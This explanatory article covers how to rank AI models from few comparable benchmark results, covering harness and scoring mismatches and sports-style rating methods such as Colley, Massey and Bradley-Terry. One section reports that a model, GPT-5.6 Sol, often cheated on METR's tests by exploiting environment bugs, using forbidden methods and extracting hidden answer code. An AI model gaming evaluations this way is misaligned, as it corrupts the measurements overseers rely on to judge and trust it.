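# Ranking AI systems by capability or safety from few comparable evaluation results

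## What it means to rank AI systems from few results

Ranking AI systems means ordering them from most to least capable, or from safest to least safe, by their test results. Buyers use rankings to choose a model, developers use them in advertising, and a regulator might use one to decide which system to examine first. People want to know where a new model ranks within days of its release, when it has only a few results and each test has been given to a different group of its competitors. Ranking would be easy if every system had been given every test under the same conditions.

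### A new model with a handful of scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models at the same time, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three companies within ten days. Suppose a buyer, or a regulator with only enough staff to examine one model, wants to rank these models by the end of the month.

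Artificial Analysis runs many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and combines the results into one index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Astra second, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable's score as 65. The order varies between individual tests. Astra beat Fable at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and on a preview test of robotics (79 to 75), but trailed it in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. On the company's index of coding agents, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

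OpenAI's own comparisons are harder to use. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. But Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. On GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test, the reported gain of 6.2 points is over GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't help someone choose between Astra and Fable.

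GDPx is a set of 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports Astra first at 19.3%, Fable second at 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth at 10.9%. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Astra ranked seventh for front-end programming in late November, 61 points behind Fable and 3 behind GPT-6 Astra.

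So Astra is first, second or seventh.

### Results, ratings and rankings

Two systems have *comparable results* when they have done the same tasks under the same conditions and scoring rule, or have competed directly against each other. The conditions include the harness, which is the software and settings a tester uses to run and score a model. The Agents' Last Exam figures are not comparable because both the tasks and the settings differed. Such mismatches are common. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which compared the previous pair of flagship models in September, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely run tests under identical conditions. It kept only evaluations with similar protocols and added four third-party benchmarks, for a total of nine. GPT-6 Astra led on five and Fable 5.1 on four.

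A *rating* is a number that estimates a system's strength. A *ranking* is the order that comes from sorting the ratings, without the distances between them. How much information this loses depends on the case. In the overall Arena table for 23 to 29 November, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, the models in fifth to tenth place are almost tied, with ratings between 1507 and 1501 and margins of error from 3 to 8 points. On GDPx, by contrast, Astra's score is nearly double that of the model four places below it.

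Ratings can come from two kinds of data. In a head-to-head contest, such as a vote on Arena, two systems attempt the same task and one is named the winner. We learn little from a win unless we know how strong the loser was, so we have to estimate every system's strength at once. A benchmark score comes from grading one system's work against an answer key or marking scheme, and it can be compared with the score of any system that later takes the same test. The score still means little without others to compare it with. The best model on GDPx's release day, Opus 5.5, scored only 12%, while Kan and colleagues say that the leader on other benchmarks often starts above 50%.

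The two kinds of data can also produce different rankings without either being wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall Arena table and Fable 5.2 is eighth, yet Fable 5.2 is 5 points ahead of Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. IT之家 cautions that Arena's votes record what users prefer and are not an absolute test of ability. Someone building a chat product may care more about the votes.

### How far a small test can mislead

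Any test contains only some of the tasks it might have contained. A model that does well on these twenty questions could have done worse on another twenty of the same kind, and the gap between its score and its true accuracy over all such questions is *sampling error*. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that gap. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, with observed accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, it is

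$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A model that answers 14 of 20 questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 70%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20}$, or about 10 percentage points. The textbook *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 50% to 90%. The "95%" means that if a tester repeatedly drew new sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

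A 95% interval is supposed to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time. The textbook formula for it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and 20 results is not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula by simulating results on 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for models with known true accuracy, then counting how often the interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The fault is clearest when a model gets every question right, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 out of 20 proved that the model never makes mistakes.

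For a single model they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that behaves much better on small tests:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For a model that answers 14 of 20 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%, so its true accuracy could plausibly be 50% or 85%. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many questions, because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of questions. Many respected benchmarks are also small. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME with 15 competition problems, MLE-Bench with 75 machine-learning contests, and LiveBench with an average of 55 examples per task. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones, since a model that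 misreads a passage may miss every question about it. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a corrected standard error for such groups.

A ranking depends on differences between systems, and here comparable results bring a real gain. Say a second model gets 11 of 20. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the uncertainties add up:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

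The lead is 15 points and so is its standard error, so the lead is very weak evidence of a real difference. Suppose instead that both models answered the same 20 questions, and that the first got right everything the second did plus three more. The tester can then take the difference in score on each question, and because the models agree on 17 of the 20, the standard error of the lead drops to about 8 points. Both standard errors are rough with so few questions, but using the same test nearly halves the uncertainty without adding any questions.

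A ranking can also use a *prior*, which is what an analyst assumes about a system's rating before counting any of that system's own results. The analyst might guess that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as strong as GPT-6 Astra. In their simplest Bayesian method, Bowyer and colleagues assume that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

### The early season

People who rate sports teams have worked on this problem for decades. Each autumn they publish rankings of American college football teams after three or four games. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) describes the difficulty. The top division has 136 teams, and each plays 12 or 13 games in a season. That makes at most 884 games for 9,180 possible pairs of teams, so more than nine in ten pairs never meet. After three weeks, the teams have played at most 204 games.

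Opponents also differ in strength. A team with three wins over weak opponents may be worse than a team with two wins and a loss against strong ones, but a ranking by record alone would place it higher. About 60% of football games take place inside a conference, a group of teams that mostly play one another. Comparing teams in different conferences therefore requires chains of results: A beat B, B beat C, C lost narrowly to D. A set of teams is *connected* when such chains link every team to every other. Early in the season the chains are few and long, and one odd result can shift every comparison that depends on it. Feldman therefore expects early rankings to change substantially as schedules become more connected, and a credible system's rankings to settle as results accumulate.

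With AI systems, shared tests take the place of games, and a hard benchmark takes the place of a strong opponent. A developer's internal tests are a little like games within a conference. GDPval v2, for example, can rank OpenAI's models against each other but doesn't show how they compare with Google's. In a *score matrix*, which has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, most of the cells are usually empty.

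Arena scores show the same early movement. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 9 to 15 November, Fable 5.2's first week, reports that Fable led Opus 5.5 by 1838 points to 1815 on the front-end table, and calls the lead clear. But Fable had 1,215 votes, and the margins of error were 21 and 12 points, so the two ranges overlapped. Two weeks later Fable had 2,159 votes and its lead had shrunk to 2 points.

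The comparison with sport is imperfect. Anyone with access to a model and enough money can run a missing test, whereas nobody can add a missing football game in the middle of a season. Developers can also leave bad scores out of their announcements, while a football team's defeats are public.

### What the order is for

Feldman, who ran a lacrosse rating site for more than twenty years, thinks many arguments about rankings are really about their purpose. He separates four ranking tasks in college sport, each of which has a fairly close counterpart in AI.

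The goal of *prediction* is to rank teams by how well they will do in future games. A company choosing a model for next year's work has the same goal, but for tasks that no benchmark contains yet. Only later results can show whether the ranking was accurate.

*Retrospective evaluation* means comparing systems' records so far. Leaderboards and claims to the "state of the art" are examples. It takes more judgement than it seems to, because someone has to decide whether margins count and which skills matter more. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on five tests and lost on four, which is the better record if every test counts equally. But one of Fable's wins was by 72.9% to 72.6% on a test of computer use, and one of Astra's was by 12 points on scientific research tasks. Feldman's distinction between the "best" team and the "most deserving" one also applies here, since a model with the strongest record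 on published tests may still be the wrong choice for new work.

*Selection* uses evidence to decide which candidates are included. For AI, this could produce a buyer's shortlist or a regulator's list of models that need further testing. A ranking alone is not enough, because the best model in a group may still fall short of what the job requires. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with those two models and four others, none met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its own capabilities index. When a cutoff falls among closely matched candidates, small rating differences decide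 which are included, and Feldman warns that these differences are often smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

*Seeding* places the selected teams in the tournament bracket according to their strength. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is deciding which model on a shortlist gets the hardest jobs, or which one a testing team with limited time examines first. Feldman notes that the college basketball committee tends to rely on results when it selects teams and on predictive ratings when it seeds them, so it uses two different orders for the same season.

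A ranking that is right for one purpose can be wrong for another, as the biology tasks on GDPx show. Kan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was the best model in that field, though they think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the tasks. Neon still belongs first for a laboratory that wants help next month, because a refusal is as useless to it as a wrong answer. But a regulator may want to know which model's biological knowledge would be most dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. A low score may reflect strict safeguards on a very capable model, so the laboratory's ranking could lead the regulator to examine the wrong company's model.

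Kan and colleagues publish a second leaderboard, which gives partial credit for incomplete work and leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment, the three fields where programs called safety classifiers sometimes block requests they classify as dangerous. They say one can argue that either leaderboard is the "correct" one. The second may well be the better choice for a buyer interested in general ability, but it doesn't help the regulator, who needs biology results from runs with the safeguards switched off.

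## Checking that the results can be compared

Before comparing two published scores, an analyst should check that they have the same benchmark version, harness, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts, scoring rule and tester. If any of these differ, the best remedy is to rerun one system under the other's conditions. When that is too expensive, or the system is no longer available, the analyst can adjust a score for a known difference, widen the uncertainty on the gap between the scores, or drop the result. People are tempted to skip the checks when they have only five results, because it is hard to give one up.

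### Version, harness and tools

Benchmarks often change without changing their names. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks just after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Astra's 61 points in September and Gemini 4 Carbon's 60 in November therefore come from different tests, and the one-point gap doesn't show that Astra is ahead. To compare the two models, readers can look up both in the same edition of the index.

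Sometimes a tester reruns old models on the new version of a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models. It could not easily rerun them all because some were no longer public and others needed major changes to the software. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the old figures for the other 19 models can still be used with wider intervals.

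The harness controls what a model sees at each step and what happens when it makes an error. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. According to the same paper, researchers often report smaller gains, of 2 to 4 points, as meaningful advances.

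One case from 2026 involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules a model must work out by playing. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

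The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Astra reasons privately before it acts, but the Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features.

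ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with memory features its developer designed. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use. That is a good reason for a customer to look at the higher score, but a ranking based on it should also use rival models' scores with their own developers' features.

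Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, so it still leads, but by 55 points rather than 92. The same mistake could reverse the order of closer rivals. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, well behind Astra, but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

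It would be convenient to measure each harness's average effect and subtract it. But that works only if a harness helps every model by about the same amount. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, and its analysis amounts to splitting each score into four parts:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + d_{mh}$$

Here $y_{mh}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the model's distance from that average, $b_h$ is the harness's distance from it, and $d_{mh}$ is the remainder. For the model Kimi K3 in Claude Code, $d$ is −6.95 points, so correcting its score for the average effect of Claude Code would still leave it about 7 points too low. The remainders also depend on which models are in the study. Leaving out one model changes $d$ for GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose harness from 4.62 to 1.92.

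There is also no best harness that everyone could adopt. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that none led consistently across seven models. The paper also cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so comparisons should use the same version of a harness.

How much the harness affects the ranking varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, where higher values mean closer agreement. The value is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the interval for OnlineMind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The paper recommends running the same models in several harnesses. If that is impossible, the analyst can widen the interval around one model's lead over another. Say the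 lead has a standard error of 3 points from sampling, and each model's score typically varies by 4 points between harnesses. If the two models ran in different harnesses, the standard error of the lead becomes $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 4^2}$, or about 6.4 points.

Tools need a separate check. ARC Prize turns them off by default and declares any exception, and it avoids web search in particular because a search could leak its unpublished tasks. In one special harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other programs for the games. ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together, and its human testers had no such tools. A harness can also contain strategies a person designed for particular tasks. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. No simple adjustment can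 correct for help that varies so much between tasks, so the analyst should rerun the test or drop the result.

### Reasoning effort and attempts

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, the scores at all six settings were between 96.7% and 99.9%. So how much a mismatch in effort distorts a comparison can depend on the harness. More effort does not always help. With reasoning off, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness, twice its score at low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run, so chance may explain part of that difference.

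Companies' labels for these settings have no common scale, so "high" may mean much more computing for one model than for another. A better comparison tests each model at several settings and uses their best scores or their scores at equal cost. If one model leads at every cost, the choice of setting doesn't affect the ranking. When developers publish results for only one setting each, as in the Agents' Last Exam comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, a lead of a few points is weak evidence.

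The number of attempts can matter as much. The software developer Simon Willison lists a GPT-6 Astra score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test. A model with a 60% chance of solving any task at each independent attempt would score 60% with one attempt and 97% with four ($1 - 0.4^4$). Another model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 60% in both cases. The analyst therefore can't convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score without a record of each attempt. With those records, the analyst can count only the first attempt for every model.

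### Scoring rule and tester

In June METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data. The model had often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that a task forbade, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with that harness.

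| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts is not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a long time horizon. The rule for handling these attempts also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

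METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Someone ranking models by capability can treat the first and last estimates as rough outer limits and avoid ranking Sol against any model whose estimate falls between them. A buyer who needs honest work can count cheating as failure, which makes the decision easier. Even then, both models need to be tested with the same prompts, because METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

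A difference in scoring rules is sometimes easy to correct. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 when one program averages the error over *tokens* (the pieces a model splits text into) and 8.79 when another averages it over words. The total error is the same, so anyone who knows the number of tokens and words can convert one figure exactly into the other.

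The last check is who ran the test. Developers choose which results to publish, and they know their own models' best settings better than their rivals'. Their published figures can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Another altered figure, for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points.

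Taking both models' scores from one independent tester is safer, but testers vary in how independent they are. For example, METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that made its post subject to OpenAI's approval, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If only a developer's figures exist, the analyst should save a dated copy and treat small leads as ties.

### A shared record of results

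Most of these checks fail because nobody wrote down the evaluation conditions. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that results from supposedly identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, the model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with one evaluation harness and 48.8 with another.

Batzner and colleagues describe Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model and the service used to run it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. It can also include the model's answer to each question. By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Anyone can contribute, and converters translate results from three widely used evaluation harnesses.

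Records of individual answers let researchers find the causes of some disagreements between results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared their answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the rerun and the official evaluation used different questions because a data-processing step had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which were scored as zero, while the rerun produced real ones. A ranking based on the official scores would have penalised Pythia for what was probably a fault in the software that served it.

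The database can't supply information that testers never reported. It allows blank fields because requiring every field would exclude most existing results. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of the rows. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When two valid results conflict, the database keeps both. Analysts also have to remove duplicates themselves. In the paper's list of the 25 most-tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears twice, once with hyphens and once without.

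### Connected and unconnected systems

Results can pass every check and still not show which of two systems is better. Suppose A and B took one benchmark, and A rated 10 points above B. C and D took a different one, and C rated 5 points above D. Ratings of 10, 0, 5 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these results, but so do 10, 0, 105 and 100. Adding the same number to C and D leaves every observed gap unchanged, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. More questions on either benchmark wouldn't help. The analyst needs a result that links the two groups, or a prior.

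A single link is enough to permit an order, but errors accumulate along a chain. Say A is 6 points ahead of B with a standard error of 3, and B is 2 points ahead of C with a standard error of 4. A is then 8 points ahead of C. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that lead is

$$SE_{AC} = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

The 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about −2 to 18 points, so C could be the better system. Averaging in a second independent chain with the same standard error would reduce that error to $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5 points.

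The formula covers only random error. If a harness that favored B raised its score by 6 points in the comparison with C, A's estimated lead over C is also 6 points too high. When the comparison of B and C is the only link between two groups, the same 6-point error affects every comparison between a system in A's group and one in C's. An analyst with limited time should therefore first check the results that link groups.

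Feldman compares the schedules of nine American college sports. His figures are approximate, and the last two columns are his estimates of how many pairs of teams play each other or share an opponent. The fifth column is the number of games divided by the number of possible opponents, which gives the largest share of the other teams that one team could play.

| Sport | Teams | Games per team | Games outside conference | Most opponents possible | Pairs that meet | Pairs with a common opponent |
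|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 136 | 12–13 | 40% | 10% | Low | Medium |
| Men's basketball | 365 | 31–32 | 35–55% | 9% | Low | Medium |
| Women's basketball | 363 | 30 | 35–45% | 8% | Low | Medium |
| Baseball | 308 | 55–60 | 45–60% | 20% | Low | Medium |
| Softball | 308 | 50–60 | 50–70% | 20% | Low | High |
| Men's lacrosse | 77 | 15–16 | 50% | 21% | Low | High |
| Women's lacrosse | 133 | 17 | 50% | 13% | Low | High |
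| Men's ice hockey | 63 | 35–40 | 30% | 65% | Medium | High |
| Women's ice hockey | 45 | 35–45 | 25% | 100% | Medium | High |

Ice hockey teams are the best connected, even though they play the smallest share of their games outside their conferences. They play many games in a small division, and a men's team plays about 11 games outside its conference (30% of its schedule), compared with 5 for a football team. Connectedness depends more on the number of links per team than on the share of links that cross between conferences. A dozen flagship models that independent testers have all run on the same few benchmarks are similarly well connected. The models in Every Eval Ever are much less connected than football teams. Even if each of its results filled a different cell of the score matrix, fewer than one cell in 200 would have a score.

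### Strength of schedule

Connected results also let an analyst account for *strength of schedule*, the average rating of the opponents a team has played. Feldman and Bomparola (2026), in *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)*, compare two methods that treat it differently. The NPI combines a team's win-loss record with the average rating of its opponents, in proportions set by a committee. Powerwise, their own method, also uses margins of victory.

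In 2025 Sewanee's women's lacrosse team won all 17 of its regular-season games, all against weak opponents. The NPI ranked it 11th and Powerwise ranked it 58th. Sewanee then lost 19–5 in the national tournament. St. John Fisher was also unbeaten, but the NPI ranked it 6th and Powerwise ranked it 4th. The Bradley-Terry model, which uses only wins and losses, can't give an unbeaten team a finite rating without a prior. Feldman and Bomparola, who are promoting Powerwise, chose these two examples and call them illustrations rather than proof.

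Massey's method, which they also cite, handles schedules with one equation for each team:

$$r_i = m_i + s_i$$

A team's rating $r_i$ is its average margin of victory $m_i$ plus its strength of schedule $s_i$, which is the average rating of its opponents. A team that wins by an average of 5 points against opponents rated −8 gets a rating of −3. A team that loses by an average of 1 point to opponents rated +6 gets +5, so it ranks higher. Since each opponent's rating depends on its own opponents, the analyst has to solve all the equations together. The equations determine only the gaps between ratings, so analysts usually set the average rating to zero. If the teams form two groups that never play each other, the equations don't determine the gap between the groups, so nobody can tell which group had the harder schedule.

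A developer that reports only easy benchmarks has given its model Sewanee's schedule.

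## Computing ratings from head-to-head results

Suppose we have four systems and only three results, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat D. Most people would rank them A, B, C, D, but A never faced D, and the results don't show how far apart any two systems are. Each rating method fills these gaps with its own assumptions, and with so few results, those assumptions affect the ratings more than the data do.

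Win percentage is the simplest method. A has 100%, B and C have 50%, and D has 0%. *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method* notes that this works for professional leagues, where each team plays a representative share of the others, but not for college football. Win percentage also fails at the start of a season, when a team that hasn't played has no percentage and a team with one win looks infinitely better than a team with one loss.

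### Colley's method

Colley starts by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every record. A team with $w$ wins in $n$ games gets the rating

$$r = \frac{1 + w}{2 + n}$$

A team that hasn't played is rated 1/2, a team with a single win 2/3, and a team with a single loss 1/3. These ratings come from a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every strength between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the formula gives the average strength, weighted by how well each fits the team's record.

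So far B and C are still tied, because the formula ignores their opponents. To bring those in, Colley rewrites the number of wins as $(w - l)/2 + n/2$, where $l$ is the number of losses. The second term is what a team would get by adding up the ratings of $n$ average opponents at 1/2 each. He replaces it with the sum of the opponents' actual ratings, which gives one equation for each team $i$:

$$(2 + n_i)\,r_i - \sum_j r_j = 1 + \frac{w_i - l_i}{2}$$

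The sum covers the opponents of team $i$, counted once per game. For the four systems, the equations are

$$3r_A - r_B = 1.5, \quad 4r_B - r_A - r_C = 1, \quad 4r_C - r_B - r_D = 1, \quad 3r_D - r_C = 0.5$$

and the solution is 0.679 for A, 0.536 for B, 0.464 for C and 0.321 for D. B now ranks above C because its only loss was to A, while C's only win was over D. An analyst without a program for solving equations can get the same answer by repetition: compute the ratings with every opponent at 1/2, put the new ratings into the formula, and continue until they stop changing. B goes from 0.5 to 0.542, then to 0.531, and settles at 0.536.

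Colley calls the method free of bias because it uses no opinions or results from earlier seasons. *Colley's Bias Free Matrix Rankings* notes that all teams start equal, so the early rankings won't look much like those of the press. But assuming that all teams are equal is also a prior, and often a poor one for new AI models. The method even rates groups that have never played each other, by setting each group's average rating to 1/2. If one group contains this year's flagship models and the other contains models small enough to run on a phone, the best phone model could get the same rating as the best flagship.

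A Colley rating is not a probability, though it looks like one. Squared2020's *Statistics of Colley’s Ranking Methodology* (2017) objects that ratings can rise above 1 or fall below 0. For example, a team that won all ten of its games against opponents with an average rating of 0.9 would get $(1 + 5 + 9)/12 = 1.25$.

### Massey's least squares

Colley ignores margins of victory to avoid rewarding teams that run up the score against weak opponents. This had become such a problem by 2001 that the organisers of the national championship told their computer rankers to drop margins or cap them at 21 points. But ignoring margins also discards information, which is scarce early in a season.

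Massey (1997), in *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*, covers a method that uses margins. It assumes that the difference between two ratings is the margin by which one team should beat the other. If $m_{ij}$ is the margin by which $i$ beat $j$, the method chooses the ratings that make the total squared error as small as possible:

$$\min_r \sum_{\text{contests}} \left(r_i - r_j - m_{ij}\right)^2$$

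Solving this gives the equations in the previous section, where a team's rating is its average margin plus its strength of schedule. If every winner in the four-system example won by 1 point, the ratings are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If B beat C by 10 points instead, the ratings become 6, 5, −5 and −6, which clearly separate two strong systems from two weak ones in a way that win-loss records would not.

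In both cases the ratings reproduce all three margins exactly. This isn't evidence that they are accurate, because four ratings can always match three results in a chain. Only a fourth result can reveal an inconsistency. Suppose A then plays D and wins by 1 point, although their ratings of 1.5 and −1.5 predicted a win by 3. The method spreads the 2-point disagreement evenly over the four contests, which halves every gap between the ratings and makes them 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75.

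*An Empirical Study of Least Squares Ratings for USA Ultimate Frisbee* (Sietsema, 2022) applied the method to a sport in which games usually end when one team reaches 15 goals. The top team, Seattle Sockeye, got a rating of 16.3, so its predicted margin over an average team was larger than a game allows. Benchmark scores have the same problem because they stop at 100%, and a chain of large leads can add up to more than 100 percentage points.

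Colley's matrix (the table of numbers that multiply the ratings in his equations) is Massey's with 2 added to each diagonal entry, as *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (2025) sets out. The 2 represents the two imaginary games, which pull every team's rating towards the middle and keep the equations solvable when groups of teams haven't played each other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

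Often there are no margins. A voter on Arena picks an answer and doesn't say how much better it was. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns wins and losses into ratings through probabilities. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the ratings of two systems, the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two systems with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A rating gap of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The analyst looks for the *maximum-likelihood* ratings, the ones that make the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each system's expected number of wins over the contests it played equals its actual number of wins. For example, if A and B played only each other and A won nine of ten contests, the ratings must give A a 90% chance of winning, which takes a gap of about 2.2.

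This fails for the four systems. A won its only contest, so the ratings would have to give it a 100% chance against B. No finite gap between their ratings does that, and widening the gap always makes the observed result more probable. A program that searches for the maximum will stop at some large gap that depends on its stopping rule.

The mathematicians Ernst Zermelo and, in 1957, Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite ratings. However the systems are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every system to every other. This is stricter than being connected. The four systems are connected, but they fail the condition because B, C and D have no win over A. The condition also fails whenever a new model wins or loses all its first contests, or when a group of strong models never loses to a model outside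 the group.

A single result, which could be a fluke, can satisfy the condition and completely change the ratings. If D now beats A, every system has one win and one loss, and the maximum-likelihood ratings go from infinitely far apart to all equal.

A prior prevents both extremes. Suppose the prior for each rating is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable ratings given both the prior and the results (the *posterior mode*) are then about 0.41, 0.06, −0.06 and −0.41. With this prior, each rating equals the system's actual wins minus its expected wins. For example, these ratings give A a 59% chance of beating B, so A has won 0.41 more contests than expected.

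The ratings give A about a 70% chance of beating D, which it has never been compared with directly. That figure depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same three results would give A a 91% chance, so the choice of prior needs its own justification.

### Elo's running update

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess, where players' strength changes and a federation wants to update ratings after each event. It uses almost the same formula as Bradley-Terry, on a different scale:

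$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A 400-point Elo lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. One unit on the Bradley-Terry scale is about 174 Elo points, so A's rating of 0.41 would put it about 72 points above average.

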